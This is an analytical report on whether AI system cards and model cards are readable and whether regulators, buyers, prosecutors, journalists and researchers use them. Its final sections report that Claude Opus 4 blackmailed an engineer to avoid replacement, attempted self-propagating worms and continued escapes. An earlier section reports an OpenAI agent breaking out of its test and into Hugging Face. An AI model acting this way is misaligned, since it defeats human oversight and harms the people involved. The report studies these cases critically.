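The record so far counts against the strongest version of the charge. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, and Anthropic then gave it more access. In November METR disputed the company's account of its own warning threshold. But neither finding did Anthropic much harm, because METR still agreed that the risk was low and nothing it wrote hindered a release. The real test will come when an assessor concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to release, and it is hard to predict from these two cases how either side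 would behave.

Where the law requires audits, as in Illinois, a developer can't avoid scrutiny by refusing all access. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from an industry levy, though neither of California's laws sets up such a system.

Until something like that exists, an assessor's criticism deserves more weight than its praise, because an assessor that depends on the developer has a motive to be lenient but no motive to be harsh. METR's doubt about the warning threshold is therefore stronger evidence than its agreement that the risk was low.

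## Checking whether the intended readers can understand the documents

Outside checks can make a system card more reliable, but they don't make it easier to read. A policy adviser with one free afternoon may learn little from an accurate 200-page card, and someone who reads every page may still misunderstand the results.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think this problem defeats most laws that require companies to inform people. Their 2010 paper, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred such laws in three American states and reviewed the research on mortgage terms, medical consent forms, contracts and other mandatory disclosures. It concluded that these disclosures rarely improve anyone's decisions.

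Many people cannot follow the words or numbers in the documents, and others understand them but lack the background to interpret them. In one study, people choosing a health plan thought that a high rate of hospitalization for pneumonia meant the plan was generous about approving hospital care, when it was a sign of a failure to vaccinate. Simpler wording helps less than one might expect, because technical terms are compact and explaining them in everyday words makes the document longer.

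Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, calls mandated disclosure perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". He distinguishes between too much information in one document and too many documents. A federal agency designed a better mortgage form that did well in the agency's tests, but a borrower signing for a loan receives at least 50 forms. Every new disclosure law takes up more of the reader's limited attention, and no agency has the authority to reduce the total number of forms.

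Much of this argument does not apply to specialists. A biologist at a government institute can interpret a table of virology scores, and reading it may be part of the job. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves describe how experts learn to recognize patterns and decide from a few facts. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of Anthropic's 319-page June card, illustrates this. Its author had already read three very similar cards and skipped what had changed little.

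But nobody is an expert on everything in a system card. A biologist may be a novice in the sections on cybersecurity or the model's internal workings. The accumulation of disclosures may also be a bigger problem for specialists than for consumers, because everyone else expects specialists to read each new card.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that a few expert readers protect everyone else, since a company can give those readers a better deal without changing other people's terms. Comcast, for instance, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration only if they found the clause and replied within 30 days. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that consumer watchdogs can get information without mandated disclosure, and often test products themselves.

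Both objections are weaker for AI. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased version of a model, so the developer's report may be their only source. Improvements prompted by the card can also reach people who never read it. After readers objected to the hidden limits on help with building frontier language models, Anthropic changed the safeguard for all users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company's apps now pass such requests to another Claude model and tell the user. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to the two professors, notes their concession that disclosure can help unsophisticated people when some other readers are sophisticated.

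### How many hours the cards take

Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The newer card covers far more, including an analysis by a psychologist. New cards are not always longer, however, and the September 2026 card is about 100 pages shorter than the June 2026 card.

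The June card has about 517,000 characters, or roughly 80,000 words, as long as many novels. The estimates in the table are based on a reading speed of 200 words a minute for ordinary prose and 100 for checking tables and methods. They are also based on the assumption that the September card has as many words per page as the June card.

| Reading | Pages | Words | Hours at 200 words a minute | Hours at 100 words a minute |
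|---|---|---|---|---|
| June card | 319 | 80,000 | 7 | 13 |
| September card | 212 | 53,000 | 4 | 9 |
| Four cards, if the other two had 200 pages each | 931 | 233,000 | 19 | 39 |

The last row is there because Anthropic published four cards in the twelve weeks from June 9 to September 1. The two that aren't in the table are for Claude Sonnet 5, published on June 30, and Claude Opus 5, published on July 24. Reading all four would take half to a full working week. That estimate excludes Anthropic's August risk report and everything from other developers, including the cards OpenAI published in July and early September.

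A specialist whose employer pays for the time could read every page, but a legislator or a journalist who also covers other subjects could not. Few people need to read it all, though. The September card has 31 pages on tests for catastrophic risk, which would take 40 to 80 minutes to read. The total length of a card therefore matters less than how long a reader needs to find and understand the part that bears on their decision.

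### What readers could not tell from a score

Even a single number can be hard to interpret. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, report on interviews with 12 people who work with AI test results, though their abstract and list of limitations give the number as ten. The participants included model evaluators at companies, government staff who run tests, and an assistant to a European Union policymaker. Their concerns came down to four questions that published results often leave open:

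- Could someone else rerun the test?
- Does the documentation explain enough to interpret the score?
- Did the developer or an independent group report it?
- Can it be compared with other scores?

Nearly all the technical evaluators brought up rerunning tests, while every policy participant brought up who had reported the result. The policy participants also wanted clear takeaways, because people in their field have little time to piece together technical details.

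Reuel and colleagues built a website that gathers scores, test settings and descriptions of benchmarks into one record and traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it shows that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the advanced part of a particular version of that test. The site shows researchers which settings are missing or differ between reports. It presents the same record to policy readers in plain sentences that explain what the test measures, its main caveat, and problems such as nobody having documented how the model was prompted.

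The site covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers, was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Several organizations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Published scores for GPT-5 on one set of math problems ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

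These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77 percent of the time in a check of 200 names, so some of the differences may come from comparing different tests. The database is also incomplete, and developers may have published some of the missing settings elsewhere. Still, a reader who finds two different scores for one model often cannot easily learn why they differ.

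Participants liked the site, and one called the time it saved "huge". But Reuel and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, and did not measure whether the site helped them understand results better or make better decisions. The site is also of limited use for judging a whole system card, because it handles benchmark scores and does not assess whether a score is good enough to make a release safe. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete documentation as evidence that a test is good.

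Shorter documents can be hard to use too. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed ten experts a conventional model card for a small program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. All ten said the amount of text made it hard to skim, and all doubted that someone without training in machine learning would know what to do with it. The researchers then gave 20 analysts without such training an interactive version, which let them try their own sentences and see warnings about unreliable results. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand, though four complained that the text, graphics and options were too much.

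### What 32,000 model cards contained

Most model cards have the opposite problem from Anthropic's. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The average card had 191 words. The table shows how many cards had each section, both overall and among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models.

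| Section | All cards | Top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they built a model but seldom where it fails. These figures may overstate how much useful information the cards contain, because Liang and colleagues detected sections by keywords and did not judge whether their content was useful. A limitations section might contain little more than a statement that the model is "not intended for production". Most of these model cards came from individuals and small teams, so they are better evidence of what people disclose voluntarily than of how frontier developers behave.

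Liang and colleagues also ran a trial of whether better cards affect how people use models. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them. These averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team added the cards in two batches in November 2022, then compared the models' weekly downloads, from three weeks before to three weeks after, with those of 92 similar models.

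In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, slightly less than the 2.4 percent for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the comparison models too. The trial gives only weak evidence that detailed cards increase downloads.

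A clear increase in downloads would still not show that anyone had understood the cards. A longer card may make a model easier to find or look more professional. If a card warns that a model is unsuitable for medical use, fewer downloads by hospitals would be one sign that the warning works. Developers care about downloads and might write better cards if these attract users, but downloads are a poor measure of whether a card helps people judge risk.

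### Summaries, common formats and AI readers

The obvious remedy for a long card is a summary. The June card has one of roughly 800 words, about 1 percent of the full text, and it includes unfavorable findings. It reports worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and states that the judgment on novel biological weapons was much less clear than for earlier models.

However, the summary in the June 11 version does not mention the disputed safeguard on building frontier language models. The changelog lists no edit to the summary, so the original probably did not mention it either. The summary also describes the risk from misaligned behavior as "low", while the body of the card describes it as "very low", a different level on Anthropic's scale. On this point, the summary made the model sound riskier than the full assessment did.

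Summaries can also make a model sound safer. Simula criticized the June card for reporting safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It cited a test by the UK's AI institute in which the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The summary omits this result and describes the model's behavior as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. A sevenfold increase may be small in absolute terms, so a useful summary would give both rates and the page where a specialist can check them.

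A single grade would be even shorter, and people do respond to simple cues. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb argues that their main criticism does not apply to disclosures that try to influence people instead of instructing them. But Bar-Gill (2021) warns in *Smart disclosure* that simple disclosures can lead people to draw false inferences and to give too much weight to whatever the disclosure measures. A buyer could not tell from a "B" for safety whether the model's problem was biological weapons or bad advice about self-harm.

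A common format would make cards easier to compare if it stayed short. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) proposes one with 217 separate items, weighted according to who is reading. Without good weighting, that many items could also overload readers. A short required section would probably help more. It would give the version tested, the score, the threshold and the name of whoever checked the result, and developers could add whatever else the model needed.

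Developers could also publish these facts in a machine-readable file. The New Republic's *Show Me the Money* describes this approach in consumer finance, where it lets others build apps from detailed data. For AI, it would save specialist groups from copying figures out of long documents. Automation also makes it easier to fill in a field. Liang and colleagues found that about 85 percent of the few environmental sections appeared to be automatically generated. But a data field suits a test score much better than an argument about why a safeguard is strong enough.

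Readers can already ask an AI model to explain a card. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* recommends this to anyone who gets confused, and two of the three models it suggests are Anthropic's own. This help is inexpensive and can answer each reader's question, but an accurate answer may omit the most important fact. Reuel and colleagues note this weakness in the AI-written benchmark descriptions on their site, where an automatic check looks for factual errors but not for missing information.

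It is therefore safer to use an AI model to find passages than to read its output in place of them. A reader could ask for the page numbers where the document describes any safeguard that changes an answer without notifying the user, then read those pages. A second model from another developer may find some passages the first missed, though both could miss the same one.

None of these studies directly tested whether people understood what they read. Liang and colleagues counted downloads, and the two interview studies mostly recorded opinions. A developer or regulator could run such a test cheaply by giving policy advisers a card and asking which version of the model the developer tested, how close it came to the danger threshold, and what result would have changed the conclusion. The advisers should get the whole card and only as much time as they would have at work, because the mortgage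 form that did well in tests still ended up in a stack of 50.

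## Tracing use by regulators, prosecutors and public buyers

People who can understand a disclosure may never open it, or may read it without changing their decisions. This matters most for officials, because a regulator can demand stronger safeguards, a prosecutor can sue, and a government buyer can spend its money elsewhere.

### How to tell whether an official used a disclosure

The easiest way to trace use is to search official documents, such as court filings, letters and parliamentary questions, for citations of developers' disclosures. Anyone can repeat such a search. But officials read a lot that they never cite. An adviser may study a system card before a meeting and leave no public trace, and the public will see little of what California officials do with the confidential summaries they receive under SB 53. The search also misses indirect use. If a reporter finds something in a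 system card and an official cites the reporter's article, the card has informed the official without being cited. Citations can also exaggerate use, since a drafter may copy a quotation from another document without reading the original.

Interviews can uncover private reading, because an official can describe what she read, what confused her and whom she called about it. But people who agree to an interview may care more about the subject than their colleagues do, few will admit that they approved a purchase without reading the paperwork, and some can't discuss open cases.

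The most convincing evidence of use is a changed decision, such as when an agency rejects a product or adds a condition to a contract and cites a fact from the disclosure as its reason. Even then, the agency might have done the same without the disclosure. Looking for changed decisions also misses a legitimate kind of use, in which an official reads a disclosure, finds nothing wrong and takes no action against the developer.

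### What vendors told American cities

The most detailed evidence concerns public buyers. The GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments started in 2023, now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for companies that want to sell AI to governments, including what the system is for, what data the vendor trained it on and how well it performs. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets. Coalition reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

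For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed 19 people who use the sheets, for about 20 hours in total. Nine were from vendors and ten from the public sector, including privacy officers, IT managers and a procurement specialist.

Two researchers scored the sheets on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, which means they gave little or no relevant information, and ten got the middle score.

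More than half of the sheets also got the lowest score for evaluation (the study gives the number as both 21 and 22). Of the 21 that reported no performance results, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no figure. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a city couldn't rerun the test or compare two products on it. Many vendors left the space for responsible AI policies blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

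The table shows some of the answers and what a buyer would still need to ask.

| Subject | A vendor's answer | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "tens of thousands of images" | What the images show and where they came from |
| Performance | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | What the test asked and what counted as accurate |
| Poor operating conditions | Outcomes "totally depend on the use case" | Which uses go badly |
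| Bias | "a mandatory human review process" | Who reviews the output and what they look for |

The vendors gave several reasons for saying so little. Some saw the sheet as advertising, understandably, since the registry may be where a customer first comes across their product. Asked about performance, one reported that its system cut the time for writing reports by 70 to 90 percent, which doesn't show whether the reports are correct. Others worried that competitors could use public-records laws to see whatever they wrote to a city.

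Many vendors also could not answer some questions because they build their products on models such as GPT-4, whose developers have not told them what is in the training data. A frontier developer's omissions therefore affect cities that may never have dealt with it. Some participants suggested that the sheet should let vendors pick their underlying model from a list. A city would then at least know which system card to read.

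### How officials used the answers

The officials wanted different things from the sheets. A finance specialist in a small city did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem. An AI program manager in a much larger city always thought about training data, because of the risks for women and people of color.

Officials who wanted to judge a product's quality found little in the sheets to help them. They can't use claims of "high accuracy" to compare two products when neither vendor explains how it measured accuracy. Agencies often relied instead on outside certificates, such as those for ISO standards, but these cover a company's general practices, not the behavior of a particular model.

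Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets work better as a way to start a dialogue than as an assessment. They base this on accounts like that of a privacy specialist in a city of more than 750,000 people, who described a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to treat the questions as a "gotcha". The answers weren't perfect, but the city and the vendor could keep talking and improve the system. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on the sheets alone, and suggest that governments combine them with independent audits, pilots or tests.

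The sheets themselves provide strong evidence that they work poorly as assessments. The evidence that they start useful conversations is weaker, because it depends on what participants remembered. Several of the follow-up questions in the study are ones that officials could ask, but there is no record that anyone did. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them good access but may have led them to people who already liked the sheet.

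The interviewed vendors all had 200 or fewer employees. A company the size of OpenAI might respond differently, because it has more lawyers and more to lose but also knows what is in its own training data. Most importantly, Kuehnert and colleagues do not report any purchase that a city abandoned or changed because of a sheet.

### What earlier studies asked

Most earlier research dealt with how to design such documents or how technology company staff use them. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) instead reports interviews with 19 people outside those companies, six from law and regulation and 13 from civil society, conducted between July and October 2023. Each participant chose one kind of document from a list that included Google's model cards and Meta's system cards, then thought aloud while reading a real example.

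The participants' main worries were that the documents put companies' needs ahead of those of people AI might harm, that companies published them mainly for models that made them look good, that everyone relied too much on transparency to bring about change, and that the documents shifted responsibility for safe use onto users. One researcher noticed that Meta's card on the Instagram feed gave only some of the rules for choosing posts, and suspected that Meta had picked harmless ones. An attorney read Microsoft's note on software that detects sentiment in text and thought the software's limitations were so serious that listing them could not justify selling it. Another participant suggested that policymakers like to ask for transparency because it annoys almost nobody.

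Participants were reacting to sample documents in a one-hour session. Kawakami and colleagues' interview guide included a question about whether participants had used such documents to investigate a harm, but the published findings concentrate on participants' concerns. The legal group could include both scholars and practitioners of AI regulation, so it is unclear how many of them made official decisions. The researchers did the study at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. If these refusals affected the sample, they probably made it friendlier to the industry, so the criticism is unlikely to come only from people who were already hostile.

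A broader review from the same year, *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), examined 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 21 empirical studies of how documentation works in practice. It found "mixed support" for the main theories of how documentation helps, such as by informing users about risks or prompting developers to think about ethics. A later version, which counts 22 studies, describes the evidence directly linking documentation to better governance as limited.

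Winecoff and Bogen sort the studies in their review into those that observed practitioners in a laboratory, those that observed them at work, and those that examined published documents. They have no category for studies of officials. They chose publications for relevance and did not try to find every one, so such studies may exist, and the review can't show whether regulators use what developers publish.

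Research on practitioners is still relevant. In one experiment, people who had a dataset's documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often saw the same concerns when a researcher asked. Both groups struggled to produce a concrete plan. Other studies found that many practitioners only skim a document before arranging a meeting to ask questions, which fits the finding that the FactSheet works best as the start of a conversation.

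### A federal duty to ask for cards

The US federal government, the country's largest public buyer, must now request model, system or data cards when it invites bids for a large language model. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set this requirement in a December 2025 memo to federal agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must also request the developer's acceptable use policy, resources for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The memo does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages the agencies that run them to follow it where practicable.

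The agency is supposed to use this material to check whether the model is truthful and ideologically neutral, as an executive order of July 2025 requires. Most system cards serve a broader purpose. The memo gives officials a reason to read about political bias and false answers, but not about biological weapons. Agencies may use the cards more broadly to compare bids if they include suitable criteria in the invitation to bid. They may also ask vendors for more, such as the methods and results of their bias tests.

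Vought also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Unlike most AI disclosures, the card therefore has a specific reader and can affect a decision about payment or the contract. But the memo is evidence only that agencies must ask for cards, and an official could meet that duty by requesting a card and filing it unread. Agencies must obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies, but the memo does not require them to record which part of a card they relied on. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

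### What fifteen attorneys general cited

On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, including those of Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped its test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, protect whistleblowers, and stop one type of cybersecurity test until it could show that it could run such tests safely.

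The attorneys general describe their account as based on public reporting. Their letter links to three news articles, from Reuters, the BBC and Tom's Hardware, as well as Hugging Face's technical timeline of the attack and OpenAI's post about the incident. They cite no system card or safety framework, although they name GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved and OpenAI had published a card for GPT-5.6 in July.

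The letter doesn't establish that these officials ignore system cards. It is about an event, and a card published with a model can't describe what goes wrong later. The second model in the test was unreleased. Staff in any of the 15 offices may also have read the GPT-5.6 card without needing to cite it, since a request to preserve evidence takes less support than a lawsuit. One letter can show only which sources its drafters cited on one occasion, and that they could make a serious demand without citing a card.

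They asked for all material on any policy or procedure meant to keep OpenAI's evaluations safe, instead of its published safety framework. The framework might have been more useful, because they could have compared OpenAI's conduct with its promises. But internal documents could reveal more than the framework, so their request may have been the better one.

The attorneys general still used OpenAI's disclosure in their letter, taking some of their key wording from its incident post. They asked OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to pursue what OpenAI called "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had in effect given them a precise description of what to ask it to stop, and they also quoted the post to specify some of the material that OpenAI had to keep.

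They would probably have written to OpenAI without the post, since Reuters and Hugging Face had already supplied most of the story. But their demands would have been vaguer, and OpenAI could more easily have disputed which tests those demands covered.

### A technical report as evidence in court

One of the 15 offices had used OpenAI's disclosures more directly two months earlier. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI and Altman of deceptive and unfair business practices and of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing its dangers. To show that they knew, Florida quotes the technical report published with GPT-4 in 2023, in which OpenAI warned that unsafe requests could lead the model to produce undesirable content, such as "advice on committing crimes".

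Florida also relies on OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, alleging that it required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems and that OpenAI squeezed the testing of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week. The complaint does not cite the framework itself, so readers have to find it to check what it required. Florida quotes a third admission from a 2025 post, in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

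This is how defenders of disclosure expect a dated record to work, since a prosecutor could still find the warning three years after OpenAI published it. But the technical report is a small part of the case. Of the 128 footnotes in the complaint's first 171 paragraphs, one cites the report and more than 20 cite a single *New Yorker* article. The complaint takes most of its allegations of harm from news reports, studies and other people's lawsuits. Nothing in it suggests that the technical report prompted Florida to sue.

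Using a warning this way may also discourage companies from publishing future warnings. A participant in the study by Kawakami and colleagues predicted this in 2023, explaining that companies' lawyers worry about liability if a company admits it knows of a harm. A lawyer who reads Florida's complaint could reasonably advise OpenAI to write blander reports.

But saying less would be risky too, because Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT's dangers. It complains that ChatGPT advertisements did not disclose that the chatbot can be wrong. A warning in a technical report may help prove that a company knew of a danger without counting as a warning to its customers. A developer would be safer putting the same warning where customers will see it.

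### Expert reports, AI institutes and legislators

Some other documents need more care as evidence of official use. Governments commissioned *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the British government published it in one of its own series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Even so, a citation of a system card in this report does not necessarily show that governments rely on such cards.

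However, the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so he had reason to read model cards without a government's prompting. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the law blog Inside Privacy. A citation of a model card in the report would show that experts found the card useful and that its contents had reached a document written for policymakers. Showing official use would require further evidence, such as a ministry acting on the cited passage.

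The British and American AI institutes pose a different problem because they test models themselves. Both tested o3 before its release, and developers report some of the institutes' results in their cards. If an institute cites a card for a result it supplied, the citation is not evidence of whether the developer's own disclosures were useful to it. Better evidence would be an institute choosing a test because of something it had read in a card, or publicly disputing a developer's figure.

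Questions in parliament are easier to trace, since the question and the minister's answer are usually public and dated, but a legislator who quotes a model card may have got the passage from a campaign group. Legislators can also act on a missing disclosure, as 60 British lawmakers did when they complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. They did not have to interpret any test results, which may be one reason so many could sign.

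Regulators' use of documents that only they receive is the hardest to trace. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, can get details that developers do not publish. Its staff could read every page and question a developer in private, and the first public sign might be a fine or a published decision. A lack of public citations would therefore be poor evidence that the office ignores the documents.

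### From reading to deciding

None of these studies or official documents identifies a decision that an official changed because of a model card, system card or safety framework. Florida's complaint comes closest, since a prosecutor used one of these documents as evidence, but the lawsuit rests mostly on other material. Among disclosures more broadly, the strongest documented case is OpenAI's incident post, which shaped what 15 attorneys general demanded, though probably not their decision to make demands. The privacy specialist's account is the best example from a public buyer, but Kuehnert and colleagues don't report what the city would have done without the FactSheet.

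The two passages that prosecutors used, the incident post and the warning about GPT-4, both describe in plain words something that went wrong or could go wrong. A lawyer can quote such a statement without explaining a benchmark. Two examples do not establish a pattern, but they suggest that a law meant to help prosecutors should prioritize prompt, specific incident reports over longer cards.

Public buyers could produce better evidence with little extra work. When a federal agency buys a language model under Vought's memo, the official in charge could record which passage of the model's card affected the purchase and how. After a year, the budget office would know roughly how often a card had led an agency to reject a product, ask for another test or add a condition to the contract. Each entry should have to include a page number, because otherwise many officials would write only "card reviewed".

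## Tracing use by journalists and researchers

The 15 attorneys general based their letter to OpenAI on public reporting. Most people who learn anything about a system card will also learn it from a journalist, so it matters what reporters take from these documents and leave out.

### One page about blackmail

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for its model Claude Opus 4. One page describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model's standing instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

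The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and more often when the new system seemed to have different values. Anthropic explained that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, the researchers had therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail or accept replacement.

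The card contains little else about the test. Anthropic did not give the number of runs, the full instructions, a sample threat or the rates for earlier models, which it described only as blackmailing in "a noticeable fraction" of cases. The number of runs affects how precise the 84 percent is. With 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 65 and 94 percent, and with 1,000, between about 82 and 86 percent.

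Anthropic also did not disclose how many versions of the scenario it tried before it found this one, though a footnote mentions "dozens of task variants" across its tests of self-preservation. This omission makes the 84 percent easy to misread. The figure can be consistent with the card's summary, which describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", because it may take a lot of work to find a scenario that produces blackmail most of the time.

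One reader was surprised to find only "several lines" on such a famous result and raised this with Stein-Perlman, who had just criticized how companies report their tests. Stein-Perlman replied that it was not obvious what details Anthropic could add about this kind of behavior, and that the company's safety case did not depend on it. But Anthropic could easily have added the number of runs and the number of discarded scenarios, and both would have helped reporters.

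### What the news outlets kept

The day after the release, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) cited the card and reported that the model had attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions" after trying less drastic methods. It left out the 84 percent figure and the fact that the researchers had closed off the alternatives. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84 percent figure in its headline, but not the test conditions.

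Other outlets were more careful. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had no ethical options. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* included the instruction about long-term consequences, and Quartz quoted the card at some length. All the outlets had access to the same page, so Anthropic's brevity can't explain why some left out the test's conditions.

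Journalists can also quote a finding without its qualification. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early version of the model. Axios quoted Apollo's finding that this version tried to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for its successors. Axios left out the end of that sentence in the card, "though all these attempts would likely not have been effective in practice."

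The story changed further as people retold it. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* (2026) quotes Betsy Atkins, chair of Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying that the models "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but in the card's test, Anthropic had given the model the emails.

Anthropic worried more about another category of results than about the blackmail. Many of its "most concerning findings" were in this category, where early versions of the model readily planned terrorist attacks when instructed to. Anthropic addressed this partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. A regulator might learn more from that accident than from the blackmail, because it concerns how carefully the company builds its models. Axios mentioned neither the attacks nor the dataset. Willison, who called the card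 "so much fun", quoted another neglected passage, about how the model usually continued an escape from Anthropic's servers once it believed one was under way. Anthropic acknowledged that this behavior was still largely present in the released model.

### The objection that researchers built the test for headlines

David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that it is easy to steer a model toward a headline-grabbing result. He found support that July in a report by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute criticized many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A year later, on Fox Business, Sacks called the blackmail research "irresponsible". He claimed the researchers had changed the prompt more than 200 times to get blackmail, that blackmail was "really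 the only logical result" of the setup, and that nobody had seen such behavior outside a test.

Sacks is broadly right about the method. Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's follow-up study, told Transformer that if a model decided to email the chief executive, the researchers would add a line saying the executive was on a plane. They kept removing options this way until the harmful one looked best. Lynch also described the aim as a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible", so the complaint about headlines is hard to dismiss.

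But blackmail was not the only logical result. The model could accept its replacement, as Lynch pointed out, and in the version with the 84 percent figure, it did not blackmail anyone in the other 16 percent of runs. The claim about real-world behavior also corrects little in the card, since Anthropic had written that the behavior did not seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher who worked on the study, argued that the company had always made clear that this was a stress test, and that researchers shouldn't necessarily be blamed for how others interpret it.

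The LessWrong post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* makes the best case for such research. It treats each test as a record of what a model does in one situation, which is worth having even if the researchers needed hundreds of attempts to find that situation. That seems right, but a single run is enough to show that a model can resort to blackmail in some situation. The 84 percent figure adds little, and it was the part most likely to make readers think the model habitually blackmails people.

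Sacks also claimed that the model was only following instructions. Anthropic could have tested this by running the scenario without telling the model to think about its goals, or without the threat of replacement. If blackmail had disappeared in the first case but not in the second, Sacks would have had a strong point. The card compares only replacements with different values, so it can't settle the question.

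### What follow-up research supplied

In June 2025, about a month after the card, Anthropic published a much larger study, which it had probably begun before the headlines. According to VentureBeat, the researchers tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from every major developer would sabotage their employers in some circumstances. Nolan (2025) put the highest rate in the headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The study showed that other developers' models had the same problem as Claude, which nobody could have learned from Anthropic's card alone. The researchers also released their scenarios so others could run them.

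One independent group reran two of the released scenarios, on blackmail and corporate espionage, for *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper mainly about a method for getting models to reason through ethical dilemmas. The group used the same kind of instructions and the same tools. Models from several companies cleanly refused to leak files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit a length limit before the model had finished, but in each of these the model had already refused the blackmail.

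This is the clearest case of a system card leading to independent research, though only through the June study. That research corrects the impression that any leading model will turn to blackmail in this situation. It can't confirm or refute the 84 percent figure, because the released scenario involves an executive instead of an engineer, and Anthropic did not describe the original in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

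The refusals may also be weaker evidence than they appear, because the scenarios had been public for about a year. A model that has seen them in training may refuse this particular blackmail and still be just as willing to do harm elsewhere. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios. Developers could still let others check a scenario by releasing it in full after replacing it.

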